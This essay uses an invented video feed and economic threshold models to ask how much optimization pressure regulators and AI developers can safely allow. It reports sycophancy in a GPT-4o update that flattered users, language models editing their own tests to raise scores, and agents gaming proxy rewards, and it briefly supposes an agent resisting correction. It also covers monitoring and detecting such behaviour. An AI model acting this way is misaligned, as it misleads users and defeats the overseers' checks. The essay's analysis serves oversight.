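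| Rise in marginal harm per unit of x | Best x (low gains, high gains) | Average loss with a charge | Average loss with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.2, 4.8 | 0.025 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 3.8, 4.2 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

When marginal harm rises gently, the best x depends mostly on what the company knows, and a charge lets the company use that knowledge. When it rises steeply, the best x hardly moves and straying from it is expensive, so the limit wins. Weitzman's general formula is:

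> advantage of a charge = σ²(C − B)/(2C²)

B is how fast marginal harm rises, C is how fast the company's marginal cost of restraint rises as it gives up more, and σ² is the variance of that marginal cost as the regulator sees it. In the example, σ² and C are both 1, so the advantage is 0.375 in the first row and −1.5 in the second. One of Weitzman's examples favoring a limit is pollution at the point where it makes a river just unfit for swimming. At the other extreme, Newell and Pizer's *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* found that a price on greenhouse gases would bring several times the expected net benefits of a quantity limit.

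The economists Kaplow and Shavell object that the case for limits assumes a single fixed rate, and that a charge that rises with the harm would do better. In the steep case above, a rate that equals 6 at x = 4 and rises by 4 per unit leads the company to choose exactly 3.8 or 4.2. They add that a regulator could also adjust a flat rate after learning that it was wrong. Weitzman had accepted part of this point, writing that his comparison would not matter if planners could adjust continually and producers responded at once. The choice of instrument therefore matters most when regulators are slow to adjust. A rising charge also requires the regulator to know the harm curve, including where it steepens, and the regulator lacks that knowledge when there may be a hidden threshold.

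### Retraining a reward model

Developers can also correct the proxy. After training a language model against a reward model, they collect judgements of its new answers, retrain the reward model on those judgements and optimize again. The judgements cover the kind of unfamiliar answers that Gao and colleagues blamed for most of the decline in their curves.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter language model. A 7-billion-parameter reward model took the place of human judges. In the first round, the target score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence when each round restarted from the original model. Keeping all the judgements from earlier rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample.

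Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth. Gains normally shrink as a correction converges, as with the feed, whose first three reviews add 12, 3 and 0.75 points. The feed converges on the peak, but these models seemed to level off with part of the gap remaining.

When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the latest version of the model instead of the original, the model overoptimized again in the second round, and its average target score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Divergence that looks smooth and harmless on a graph can therefore be hard to undo by further training, although a developer who has kept the old version can return to it. The models were small and the judges simulated, so the three-round plateau may not apply to commercial systems.

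### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began fully restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April, a process that took about 24 hours.

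The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before launch, the standard evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour had a section against it, as a former OpenAI safety researcher pointed out to Fortune (2025). The company relied on the positive results and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

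The rollback was fast, starting four days after the rollout began. The user trial was a poor test of the update. It measured whether people liked the answers, and the new reward signal had trained the model to produce answers people liked, so the trial could hardly have caught a model that was too eager to please.

The individual changes had also looked beneficial when tested separately, and OpenAI evaluated the combined model, but not for sycophancy. Changes that help separately can do harm together even when their effects vary smoothly. Suppose two changes of sizes a and b improve the target by a + b − 3ab. When a and b are both 1, each change adds 1 on its own, but together they subtract 1. When both are 0.25, together they add about 0.31, so smaller steps would have been safer.

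OpenAI has since promised to add that test, offer an opt-in trial phase, and block launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good. It published no curve of sycophancy against optimization pressure, so the episode doesn't show whether the divergence was smooth. It also didn't report how the update affected users, at a time when ChatGPT had 500 million of them each week. Restoring the old model would not necessarily undo decisions people had made on the new one's advice.

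### What stepwise correction needs

An adaptive policy only works if someone measures the target and the results reach whoever sets the rules. Williams and Brown accept that a non-adaptive approach is reasonable where effective monitoring is impossible or where its results can't change the strategy.

The harm has to be reversible in practice as well as in principle. IIASA's summary gives the example of the Santee River in the United States, which engineers diverted into Charleston Harbor. The diversion trapped silt and pollutants and increased the cost of dredging. It also generated electricity, which made it politically impractical to send the river back.

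Correction also has to be faster than drift. Suppose the feed's peak moves by d between reviews while the curve keeps its shape. Even with up-to-date measurements, x eventually trails the peak by d/(2k) at each review, because at that distance the correction equals the drift. With k = 0.25 and d = 0.5, x trails by 1 and the loss is 1 point. With d = 2, it trails by 4 and the loss is 16 points, which is all the value the feed could provide. A larger k would reduce this lag, but late measurements rule that out.

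The speed of AI development is the usual argument for adaptive rules, but it is also a problem for them. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, argue that fixed laws can't keep up with a technology where expert knowledge can be out of date within months. They acknowledge that flexible rules risk weak oversight and capture by industry. Adaptive rules also depend on timely evidence, and OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. If it takes a year to learn how one version affects people's wellbeing, the finding will describe a version that is already several updates old.

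### When the monitor is a proxy too

Regulators can't observe wellbeing directly, so they have to rely on surveys, experiments or expert panels, which are also proxies. A company whose revenue depends on a survey score has a reason to game it, perhaps by surveying users when they are most cheerful. Training has a similar problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that when evaluators and models adapt to each other, they often converge on shared blind spots instead of eliminating them.

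On a smooth curve, a monitor can be somewhat wrong and still be useful. If the measured slope is always too high by b, the reviews settle at x = 4 + b/2 and the loss is b²/4. The loss is a quarter of a point when b = 1 and 4 points when b = 4. A bias that grows is more dangerous. As the company gets better at gaming the survey, x rises gradually and each review appears to justify the last. By the time b reaches 8, the reviews hold the feed at x = 8, where the measured slope is zero but the target is worth nothing.

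One defence is to keep the monitor out of training. Companies may still use it to choose which version to release, because picking the best of six versions puts much less pressure on a measure than thousands of training steps do. Regulators can also refresh the monitor, as developers do with reward models. The evidence for refreshing is weaker than it looks, because Wolf and colleagues' experiment took its fresh judgements from a fixed model that training could not influence. Human judges are easier to influence, as the thumbs-up ratings showed.

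The best protection is an occasional check by a different and more expensive method, such as randomly choosing some users to stay off the feed for a month and comparing how they fare with other users. Such a study is too slow to guide every review, but it only has to estimate b often enough for the regulator to notice that the bias is growing.

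## What policy works best if there is a threshold nobody can locate?

If nobody can locate the threshold, the best policy is usually a cap that regulators set in advance, at a level that depends mostly on how much people would lose by crossing the threshold. Step-by-step correction works poorly because the target metric keeps improving until the threshold is crossed. The problem is harder when harm appears late, since the threshold may already have been crossed. The best response can then be to retreat sharply or not at all, depending on whether retreating would reduce the damage.

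### A margin for a known threshold

Suppose everyone knows that the invented feed's threshold lies at x = 6. A regulator still shouldn't permit 6, because a company can't hold intensity exactly at the permitted level. Retraining the ranking model or adding a batch of new videos pushes it up or down a little. If these variations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, a limit of 6 leads to a crossing half the time. Only 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.326 standard deviations above its centre, so a 1% chance of crossing requires:

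> limit = 6 − 2.326 × 0.5 ≈ 4.84

The *margin* is the distance between the limit and the threshold, here 1.16. It reduces the target by about 4.7 points, because each unit of intensity adds 4 points. A company that halved the variation would need only half the margin.

A 1% chance must also be tied to a time period. If intensity varies independently from month to month, a 1% chance each month becomes 11% over a year and 70% over ten years. Keeping the ten-year chance to 1% requires a limit of about 4.12.

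The size of the disaster, L, has surprisingly little effect on the best limit. If intensity varies only once, the limit that maximizes the target's expected value is about 4.87 when L is 40 and 4.51 when L is 400. The tail of a bell curve thins out so fast that a slightly wider margin makes disaster much less likely.

### Hiding the threshold

Now return to the original threshold world, where the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10 and the company controls intensity exactly. At intensity x, the chance of having crossed is x/10. The target is worth 4x if the feed is still intact and −L if it isn't, so on average:

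> expected value = (1 − x/10) × 4x − (x/10) × L = (4 − L/10)x − 0.4x²

This peaks where its slope, 4 − L/10 − 0.8x, is zero:

> best x = 5 − L/8

| Size of the disaster, L | Best cap on x | Chance of crossing at that cap | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50% | 10 |
| 8 | 4 | 40% | 6.4 |
| 24 | 2 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 40 or more | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Even when L is zero, the threshold lowers the best cap from 10 to 5, because crossing it means losing the benefits of the feed. A larger loss L lowers the best cap further, and a large enough one makes a complete ban the best policy. A regulator who knows only that a threshold exists therefore can't tell whether to set the cap at 4 or 0.

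If L is uncertain, the best cap depends on its average, provided that the size of the disaster is unrelated to where the threshold lies. For example, a 90% chance of a loss of 4 and a 10% chance of a loss of 204 give an average of 24. The best cap is then 2, and it is that low mostly because of the unlikely severe case.

With L at 8, the best cap carries a 40% chance of permanent disaster, which many regulators would refuse. A regulator who insisted on a 1% chance would have to set the cap at 0.1, which would be best if L were about 39. Requiring the risk to stay below 1% therefore implies a strong judgement about how bad the disaster would be, even if nobody states it.

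When the threshold's location is uncertain, the calculated risk of crossing it rises gradually instead of jumping at one point. The natural-resources blog Pannell Discussions gives an example in which preventing a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 removes the whole risk if the threshold is known to lie between them, but only 4 percentage points of risk if its location is uncertain. The feed's expected value also rises and falls smoothly around its peak, and a cap that misses the best level by one unit lowers the value by only 0.4 points on average.

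But nobody can find the peak of this curve by measuring, because the curve describes the regulator's beliefs. The measured slope is 4 at every level until the collapse, so the correction rule from the smooth case, with k at 0.25, would raise x by one unit at every review until the feed crossed the threshold.

### Why survival is no reason to go further

Suppose L is 8, the feed has reached the best cap of 4, and nothing has gone wrong. A company might argue that this record has earned it another unit. The threshold can't lie below 4, so it is now equally likely to lie anywhere from 4 to 10, and the next unit crosses it with a probability of 1/6. At the start, the chance for a single unit was 1/10. If the step succeeds, the target gains 4 points. If it fails, the target loses the 16 points it already had and 8 more:

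> expected change = (5/6 × 4) − (1/6 × 24) ≈ −0.7

Each successful step has raised both the risk of the next unit and the amount at stake. The original calculation already accounted for the possibility of reaching 4 unharmed, so reaching it is no reason to revise the cap.

Having survived so far is no reason to cut back either, as long as crossing the threshold would be visible at once. With L at 24, the best cap is 2, but a company that has already reached 5 unharmed knows that 5 is safe. It would lose 12 points by cutting back to 2, without preventing any harm. Liski and Salanié (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, though the economists Tsur and Zemel obtained it first. Below a certain level, the best plan is to climb to it, and above that level there is a range in which the best plan is to stay put. A regulator who followed this advice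 would let companies keep whatever level they had reached, which favours those that climbed fastest before the rules arrived.

The argument depends on what people believed beforehand. Suppose they thought there was a 50% chance of a threshold somewhere between 0 and 2, and a 50% chance of no threshold. Reaching 2 unharmed would then show that there was no threshold, and the feed could safely go to 10. With L at 24, the gamble of going to 10 is worth 8 points on average, while the best cap under the original beliefs was 2. Liski and Salanié rule out such cases by assuming that the risk of the next unit never falls as the level rises. A company that wants credit for its safe record should therefore explain why anyone would have expected trouble earlier.

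Climate economists have worked through a detailed version of this problem. *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) adds an unknown temperature threshold to DICE, a standard model of the world economy and climate. The threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest temperature so far and an upper bound, set at 4.27°C of warming in the main runs. On that assumption, warming from 1.0 to 1.1°C carries a 3% risk of crossing the threshold, and going from 3.0 to 3.1°C carries an 8% risk.

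One of Lemoine and Traeger's tipping points doubles the long-run warming caused by a given rise in carbon dioxide. The possibility of crossing it raises the best carbon tax for 2015 from about $10 to $13.50 per tonne, and lowers peak warming from 3.3 to 2.8°C if the threshold isn't crossed on the way. In the published version, *Watch Your Step* (2014), they emphasize that the increase in the tax also grows over time. Yet by the same arithmetic, warming of 2.8°C still has a roughly 58% chance of crossing the threshold, compared with 73% at 3.3°C. In this model, the threat of an irreversible shift justifies a substantially tighter policy, but not one that comes close to guaranteeing the threshold won't be crossed. Assuming a larger loss from crossing would justify tightening policy further.

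### Do small steps make the climb safer?

Raising the feed from 0 to 4 in a single step has a 6 in 10 chance of success. Taking four steps of one unit gives:

> 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 = 6/10

Moving in small steps does not reduce the risk, because the feed passes through the same range either way. *Threatening thresholds?* (Diekert, 2017) explains this with a freshwater reservoir that salt water will ruin if its users draw it down past an unknown level. Each increase in use shows only whether the new level is safe, not how close it is to the threshold. Diekert proves that a single owner should experiment at most once, since several small steps carry the same total risk as one large step and delay the benefits. He also shows that the more valuable the present safe level is, the smaller the step beyond it should be.

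This removes one common argument for releasing a technology in stages, but others remain. Small steps help if the damage depends on how far the system overshoots the threshold. In the example, a single step to 4 that crosses the threshold overshoots it by 2 units on average, while one-unit steps overshoot by half a unit. If a company could undo any overshoot of less than half a unit, steps of a quarter of a unit would make the threshold almost harmless. Diekert finds that repeated experiments are worthwhile only when damage depends strongly enough on the overshoot. He attributes the gradual learning in Lemoine and Traeger's model partly to this dependence and partly to how capital builds up over time, which limits the planner's choices.

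Steps can also help if the system shows signs of strain before it breaks, or if harm takes time to appear, because a pause between steps lets late evidence arrive. The protection comes from the waiting, so a company that takes ten small steps in a week gets very little of it.

### What learning costs

A threshold makes experiments both more valuable and more dangerous. In the feed example with L at 24, a regulator who knew exactly where the threshold was and had perfect control could stop just short of it, and the target would average 20 points. Without that knowledge, the best cap is worth 1.6. But the only experiment on the feed itself that would reveal the location is one that crosses the threshold and destroys the feed.

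Lindkvist and Norberg (2014), in *Modeling experiential learning*, simulated a manager who learned to harvest a renewable resource purely by trial and error. When the resource grew smoothly, the manager reached 90% of the efficiency of a manager who understood it perfectly. When the researchers added a tipping point, this fell to 65%, because experiments could make the resource collapse. They suggest that learning works better when the manager experiments moderately, values future stocks highly and adjusts only modestly to each new finding. The percentages come from one simulated resource and one learning algorithm, but the direction makes sense because a resource that grows smoothly can recover from a bad experiment.

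Planning experiments doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In simulations of phosphorus pollution in a lake with an unknown threshold, active managers experiment across a wide range of conditions, but their expected gain over passive managers is small.

### When the threat of collapse weakens caution

In the cases so far, holding back has reduced the risk of disaster. When it doesn't, the threat of a collapse can justify using a resource more heavily. In *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010) studied whether the managers of a fishery that might suddenly change for the worse should leave more or fewer fish in the water than they would without that threat.

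| What the shift does | Managers can't affect its chance | Its chance falls as the stock grows |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys the stock | Fish more | Could go either way |
| Makes the stock grow more slowly | No change | Fish less |

Fish left in the water are an investment. If a shift in the ecosystem may kill them all whatever the managers do, the investment is worth less and it makes sense to catch more now. If a larger stock makes the shift less likely, leaving fish in the water also works as insurance. When the shift would destroy the stock, the first motive favors catching more and the second favors catching less. When it would only slow growth, the surviving fish keep their value, so only the insurance motive applies and it makes sense to catch less.

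A risk of collapse can either lower or raise the best stock to maintain. Suppose the stock s runs from 0 to 1 and grows by s(1 − s) a year, with future income discounted at 5% a year. Without any risk of collapse, the best stock satisfies 1 − 2s = 0.05, so s is 0.475. A fixed 10% yearly risk of total collapse adds 0.10 to the right-hand side and lowers the best stock to 0.425. If the risk instead falls steeply as the stock grows, at 0.2(1 − s) a year, the best stock rises to 0.625. If the risk barely depends on the stock, at 0.11 − 0.02s a year, the best stock is only 0.44.

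For a feed, the stock could be users' goodwill, which compulsive videos use up. A company that believes its users will soon leave anyway has a reason to exploit their attention while it lasts. The size of the possible collapse is therefore not enough to justify restraint, and someone who argues for it also has to show that it would make a collapse less likely.

Brozović and Schlenker (2007), in *Resilience, Uncertainty, and the Role of Economics in Ecosystem Management*, found that greater uncertainty about a threshold can first strengthen and then weaken the case for cutting pollution. They modelled a lake that receives an extra load of pollution whenever its pollution passes a threshold, although the lake can recover. Managers who know they are just below the threshold gain nothing from cutting further. With moderate uncertainty, a cut noticeably lowers the chance of crossing. With extreme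 uncertainty, the threshold could be almost anywhere, so an affordable cut hardly changes that chance.

The same thing happens with the feed's permanent threshold. Suppose L is 24 and the regulator's beliefs about the threshold follow a bell curve centred on 6.

| Standard deviation of the beliefs | Best cap on x |
|---|---|
| 0 (location known) | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 5.1 |

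The loose cap in the last row, which may look strange, follows from how wide the assumed beliefs are. With beliefs that wide, there is a 23% chance that the threshold lies below zero, so that disaster strikes even if the company switches the feed's optimization off, and a 31% chance that it lies above 10, where the feed can't reach it. Restraint achieves nothing in either case. Someone who doubts that a disaster could happen at zero intensity should reject that row and its cap.

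The table, read from the bottom up, shows how research might change policy. Narrowing the beliefs from 8 to 4 should tighten the cap, and narrowing them further should loosen it. Brozovic and Schlenker (2011), in *Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold*, use this pattern to explain a common disagreement among regulators over whether to cut pollution or avoid costly cuts until they know more. Both sides can be reasoning correctly from the same goals and model of the lake if they start with different degrees of uncertainty.

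### Harm that may already be on its way

The problem changes if a threshold can be crossed unnoticed. Liski and Salanié distinguish between when a catastrophe is triggered and when it occurs. They compare this to a skater on thin ice, who may still turn back after the first crack. Their planner, however, can't observe the trigger, only the catastrophe itself. The planner must therefore estimate the *legacy of the past*, the chance that earlier actions have already triggered a catastrophe that hasn't occurred yet.

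Suppose the feed jumps straight to x = 4, and that harm takes two years on average to appear after a crossing, with the same chance of appearing in every month. After t years without harm:

> legacy = 0.4e^(−t/2) / (0.6 + 0.4e^(−t/2))

The legacy is 40% on the first day, 29% after one year, 20% after two and 8% after four. A feed that rose to 4 by one unit a year would have a legacy of 22% on arrival, because there would have been time to see that its early increases were harmless. All these feeds have the same intensity and the same clean record, but they warrant different levels of suspicion, so a regulator needs to know when a company raised the intensity as well as its current level.

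Liski and Salanié prove two theorems that give opposite answers about what a regulator should do when the legacy is high. Which theorem applies depends on which is higher, the level where the planner would stop if certain that nothing had been triggered or the level where the planner would settle if certain that a catastrophe was coming.

If the level for a catastrophe that is certain is the higher one, the planner never retreats. This happens when lowering the pressure would do little to reduce the damage. A high legacy then leads the planner to go further, because the benefits may not last and a new step can trigger a catastrophe only if no earlier step already has. On the day the feed reaches 4, moving on to 5 has a 10% chance of triggering the disaster. After four years without a disaster, the chance is 15%, because it is now more likely that no earlier step has triggered one. In a version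 of the model with an unknown carbon budget, Liski and Salanié find that above some critical legacy the best plan is never to stop, which makes the catastrophe certain.

If the level for a certain catastrophe is the lower one, a sufficiently high legacy calls for a sharp retreat. Suppose each unit of intensity in force when the harm arrives makes it worse by 40 points, perhaps because more people have come to depend on the feed. If a crossing has happened, harm arrives at a rate of 0.5 per year. Keeping one unit of intensity for a year therefore has an expected cost of:

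> legacy × 0.5 × 40 = 20 × legacy

The same unit is worth 4 points a year, so it isn't worth keeping while the legacy exceeds 20%. A feed that has just jumped to 4 should drop to zero at once, stay there for about two years, and return to 4 if nothing has happened. If the figure were 4 points instead of 40, the expected loss would be at most 2 points a year, so the feed should never be reduced.

Liski and Salanié illustrate this pattern with a pandemic in which too many infections could break the health system. In one simulation, the planner inherits 230 infections (in the model's units), imposes a complete lockdown, and later lets infections climb back to 230 as the fear of a hidden collapse fades. A higher inherited level makes the lockdown longer but doesn't change the final level. The lockdown limited the damage during the period when a collapse was most likely, so the return to 230 doesn't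 show that it was a mistake.

So the same suspicion can support either pulling back now or carrying on because it's too late to matter. The choice depends on how much pulling back would reduce the harm if it came, which regulators can investigate without locating the threshold. They should be wary of relying on the assessment of a company that profits from carrying on.

Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, study a case where each action adds to a total that can't be reduced, like carbon in the air. Once the total passes an unseen tipping point, a catastrophe can happen at any time and end all further benefits. In one example, there is a 90% chance that the planner is past the tipping point from the start, and a 10% chance that it lies ahead at a total of 10. The planner begins with an action of 1.85 per period, close to the 2 that would be best if the future didn't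 matter. A planner who knew that the tipping point lay ahead would begin at 0.59.

With each quiet period, the planner thinks it less likely that an early crossing has occurred, and so becomes more careful. After about five periods, the planner's estimate of that probability has fallen from 90% to 6%, and the planner, who began boldly, is acting more cautiously than one who knew the threshold's location from the start. Guillouet and Martimort call this a pseudo-learning effect because surviving changes the planner's beliefs but never reveals whether a crossing has occurred.

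A long period without harm therefore has opposite implications in the two papers. Liski and Salanié's planner, who is in lockdown, has reason to relax because the feared harm probably isn't coming. In Guillouet and Martimort's model, the planner has reason to slow down because there is probably still something to protect. The implications differ because the first planner has cut back and is returning to levels already reached, while the second can only move to new ones.

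Guillouet and Martimort also find that a planner can become bolder again near the highest level at which the tipping point could lie. By then a crossing has almost certainly happened, so restraint seems pointless. A planner who could see a crossing immediately would stay careful up to that level. Better detection would therefore be useful even if it came too late to prevent a crossing, because it would keep people from abandoning restraint while the system was still intact.

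### Which assumptions carry over to AI?

None of these economists studied AI systems that optimize a metric, and several of their assumptions fit such systems badly. The assumption that carries over most safely is that good results below a threshold give little indication of where it is. The larger traffic networks that blocked the highway ramp and the language models that returned to editing their tests had both switched to a different way of getting a high score. Steady progress with the old method gave little indication of when they would switch.

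The assumption that the threshold stays in the same place is much weaker. A company at 5 relies on it when it treats 5 as safe. But the threshold may change with a new version of the model, new users or new tools. If each update has just a 2% chance of moving the threshold below the present level, five updates a year create a risk of almost 10%, even if the company never raises the pressure. In that case, a safe record should no longer count as evidence of safety once the system changes substantially.

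Diekert assumes that people have already learned all they can from similar cases. He compares this to inflating balloons. Someone who has inflated enough of them knows roughly what size is safe, but not when a particular one will burst. AI developers are still near the start of that process and, unlike the owner of a single reservoir, they can use one system to learn about others. Suppose ten separate feeds share one threshold, with L at 24. If each keeps to the cap of 2, they can expect 16 points in total. If one feed climbs slowly until it breaks, the other nine can operate just below that level and average almost 20 points each. After subtracting L for the disaster, the total is about 156.

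The users of the sacrificed feed would bear the whole loss, which is a strong reason to look for the breaking point in a simulation or on a model with no users. The gain also depends on the feeds sharing a threshold. In the experiments on reward hacking, the same proxy could look safe when researchers varied network size but fail when they trained for longer. A breaking point found in one system is therefore much stronger evidence about similar systems under similar pressure than about others.

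Irreversibility varies more among AI systems than among ice sheets. A developer can restore an old model within a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If the harm ends with the rollback, L is small and the best cap is high. L is much larger if people have come to depend on the system or have acted on its bad advice, and it could be enormous if a capable agent resisted correction. Because the best cap depends heavily on L, a single limit for every use of AI would be too strict for some uses and too loose for others.

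Whether a crossing is visible also depends on the target. Developers can often see reward hacking in a coding model soon after it starts, if they look for it. Harm to users' wellbeing may take years to show, so models with a hidden legacy fit recommendation feeds and chatbots better than those in which everyone notices the crossing. For these products, a first year without visible harm is weak evidence of safety, and a company that raised optimization pressure quickly should expect closer scrutiny than one that reached the same level slowly.

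The hardest part to transfer is the starting belief about where the threshold might be. Climate scientists can use physics and the Earth's past to argue about a plausible range of temperatures. Nobody has a comparable basis for saying that a feed's threshold lies between 0 and 10, and the best cap depends heavily on that range. If the threshold could lie anywhere from 0 to 20, the best cap would be 10 − L/8. A disaster with an L of 40, which justified a complete ban under the narrower range, would then justify a cap of 5.

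## Can monitoring give warning before a threshold is crossed?

Monitoring can warn people before a system crosses a threshold, but only if the system shows signs of strain beforehand and people can respond in time. Some lakes meet both conditions, and researchers have used early signals to prevent an algal bloom. AI systems that switch to a new way of raising their score tend to show little strain first. The most promising method for these systems forecasts a known kind of reward hacking before training starts, using earlier training runs in which that hacking became dominant.

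### How early a warning has to come

Suppose the intensity of the invented feed grows by 0.5 a month. A warning appears when the feed is 1 unit below its threshold, and the company needs 3 months to halt the growth. Intensity rises by 1.5 in that time, so the feed overshoots the threshold by 0.5 despite the warning. A warning is useful only if:

> warning distance > speed of approach × response time

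With the same warning, the company would have stopped in time if intensity had grown by less than 0.33 a month, or if the company had responded in less than 2 months. The response time starts when the feed comes within the warning distance and ends when intensity stops rising, so it includes the detection lag and any argument about whether the warning is real. If the measurements are a month old, the response takes 4 months in all, and intensity must grow by less than 0.25 a month for the company to stop in time.

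AI products often change in jumps, because an update can replace the whole model. An update that raises intensity by 2 could move the feed from 1.5 units below the threshold to 0.5 above it without triggering any warning. Each update therefore has to be smaller than the warning distance and followed by a pause long enough to take a measurement.

### Slower recovery before a collapse

In the invented threshold world, the target rises by 4 points per unit until it collapses, so it gives no warning. Some real systems show strain by taking longer and longer to recover from small disturbances as they near a tipping point. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, by Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, describes this as *critical slowing down*.

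A system recovers from small disturbances more slowly as it nears a tipping point, just as a ball rolls back to the centre of a bowl more slowly if the bowl gets shallower. In the simplest example that Scheffer and colleagues give, the system has a healthy state at a and a border at b, beyond which it doesn't return. A small disturbance dies away at a rate of c(b − a), where c is a constant. Halving the distance between a and b doubles the recovery time, and at the tipping point, where a and b meet, the system doesn't recover at all.

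Ecologists can often detect this without disturbing anything, because weather and other random shocks do it for them. Let a now stand for the share of a disturbance that remains at the next measurement, and σ² for the variance of the shocks. The variance of the system is then:

> variance = σ²/(1 − a²)

The system's variance is 1.3 times that of the shocks when half of each disturbance remains at the next measurement, 5.3 times when 90% remains, and 50 times when 99% remains. Successive measurements also become more alike. Scheffer and colleagues simulated a population at maximum harvest rates of 1 and 2.6. The population was closer to collapse at the higher rate, where the correlation between successive states was 0.90, compared with 0.76 at the lower rate. The standard deviation was 0.091 at the higher rate and 0.016 at the lower one.

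A manager could also test a system deliberately, with a disturbance too small to push it over the threshold. If the system recovers more slowly near the threshold, as the theory predicts, the test could show that the threshold is close without crossing it.

Monitoring has given early warning in real lakes. In an experiment that the University of Virginia describes, researchers gradually added nutrients to one lake and stopped when its measurements passed limits they had set in advance. Algae growth there quickly declined, while a large bloom formed in a second lake that kept receiving nutrients. The warning came more than two weeks before the bloom, and the researchers could cut off the nutrients immediately. An earlier test at Peter Lake also succeeded, but UW–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* reports that the method needs intense and continuous monitoring,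 which may be impractical elsewhere.

### Signals that arrive too late

Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009), in *Turning back from the brink*, asked whether such signals leave enough time to act. They simulated a lake fishery that could collapse because anglers caught too many fish, or because building along the shore removed the places where young fish hide. Large increases in the signals appeared only once the collapse had begun. Restricting angling, which managers can do quickly, could still save the fishery at that point, but restoring the shoreline would be too slow. According to Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009), restricting angling could prevent a permanent change even 10 years into the collapse, whereas restoring habitat had to start at least 45 years before it.

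Contamin and Ellison (2009), in *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems*, reached a similar result for a simulated lake polluted by phosphorus. Even when they acted quickly and intensively, managers needed at least 20 years' warning to bring the chance of collapse below 5%. The warning they needed grew exponentially as their response became slower. Part of the delay came from farm soil around the lake, which goes on releasing phosphorus long after farmers stop adding it.

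A feed could have both kinds of delay. A company can change its ranking formula in a day, but viewers' habits and the videos creators have learned to make may take much longer to change. If those habits push the system towards its threshold, the slower response time is the relevant one.

### Missed warnings and false alarms

Early studies of these signals mostly looked at systems already known to be heading for collapse, which made false alarms easy to overlook. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) measured both false alarms and missed warnings. For each of three data sets, they fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system approaching collapse. They then simulated 500 records from each model and checked how well rising variance distinguished the two sets of records.

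| Data set | Collapses detected, if 5% of stable systems set off an alarm | Stable systems that set off an alarm, if it detects 90% of collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 49% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory tank | 5.0% | 81% |
| Ice-core record of a past glaciation | 5.4% | 93% |

In the last two rows, the signal is little better than chance. A more demanding method, which compares how well the two models explain the data, detected 61%, 34% and 100% of collapses at the same 5% false-alarm rate. But these figures are a best case, because Boettiger and Hastings assumed they knew what kind of collapse to expect.

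Whether to act on an unreliable alarm depends on the stakes. Suppose that 5 of 100 feeds, all at x = 4, are about to cross a threshold, and that cutting x to 3 would save them. With L at 24, the cut gains 36 points for a feed in danger and loses 4 points for a safe one, so it is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 10%. At the simulated population's error rates, an alarm set to detect 25% of collapses would go off for about 6 feeds, and the cut would be worthwhile because 21% of them would be in danger. An alarm set to detect 90% would go off for about 51 feeds, but only 9% of them would be in danger, so the alarm alone wouldn't justify the cut.

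When L is zero, the cut is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 25%, and neither alarm raises it that high. When L is 400, the cut is worthwhile above about 1%. Even a feed with no alarm has a slightly higher chance of danger than that, so every feed should cut. Alarms this weak therefore affect the decision only for medium-sized disasters.

Some collapses give no warning. A sudden shock can push a system across a threshold that was still far away, and conditions can change too quickly for a trend to appear. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, show that the usual signals can also be absent in fairly simple ecological models that approach collapse gradually. Predicting whether a signal will appear requires detailed knowledge of the coming collapse, which people often gain only afterwards. False alarms can also be systematic.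 Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the signals but never collapse.

A feed is more like a financial market than a lake, since feeds and markets both consist of people reacting to one another. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* found that variability rose before every known crash it examined, although the markets showed no critical slowing down. Variability also rose strongly seven times without a crash following, and it did not indicate when a crash would come.

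These signals may also fail to reveal a coming jump in an AI system for a more basic reason. Critical slowing down happens when the present state becomes less stable. But the larger neural networks that blocked a highway ramp had found a higher-scoring strategy, and merging didn't have to become unstable first. The theory fits the users of an AI product better than the model, because people have habits that can recover from a disturbance.

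### Comparing a model with a trusted one

Pan and colleagues concluded from their traffic and pandemic simulations that extrapolating visible trends would not catch every case of reward hacking. They proposed monitoring with a detector that compares a new network with a smaller one that people have checked and found acceptable. It measures how much the two networks' actions differ in the same situations, and a large difference is a reason for suspicion.

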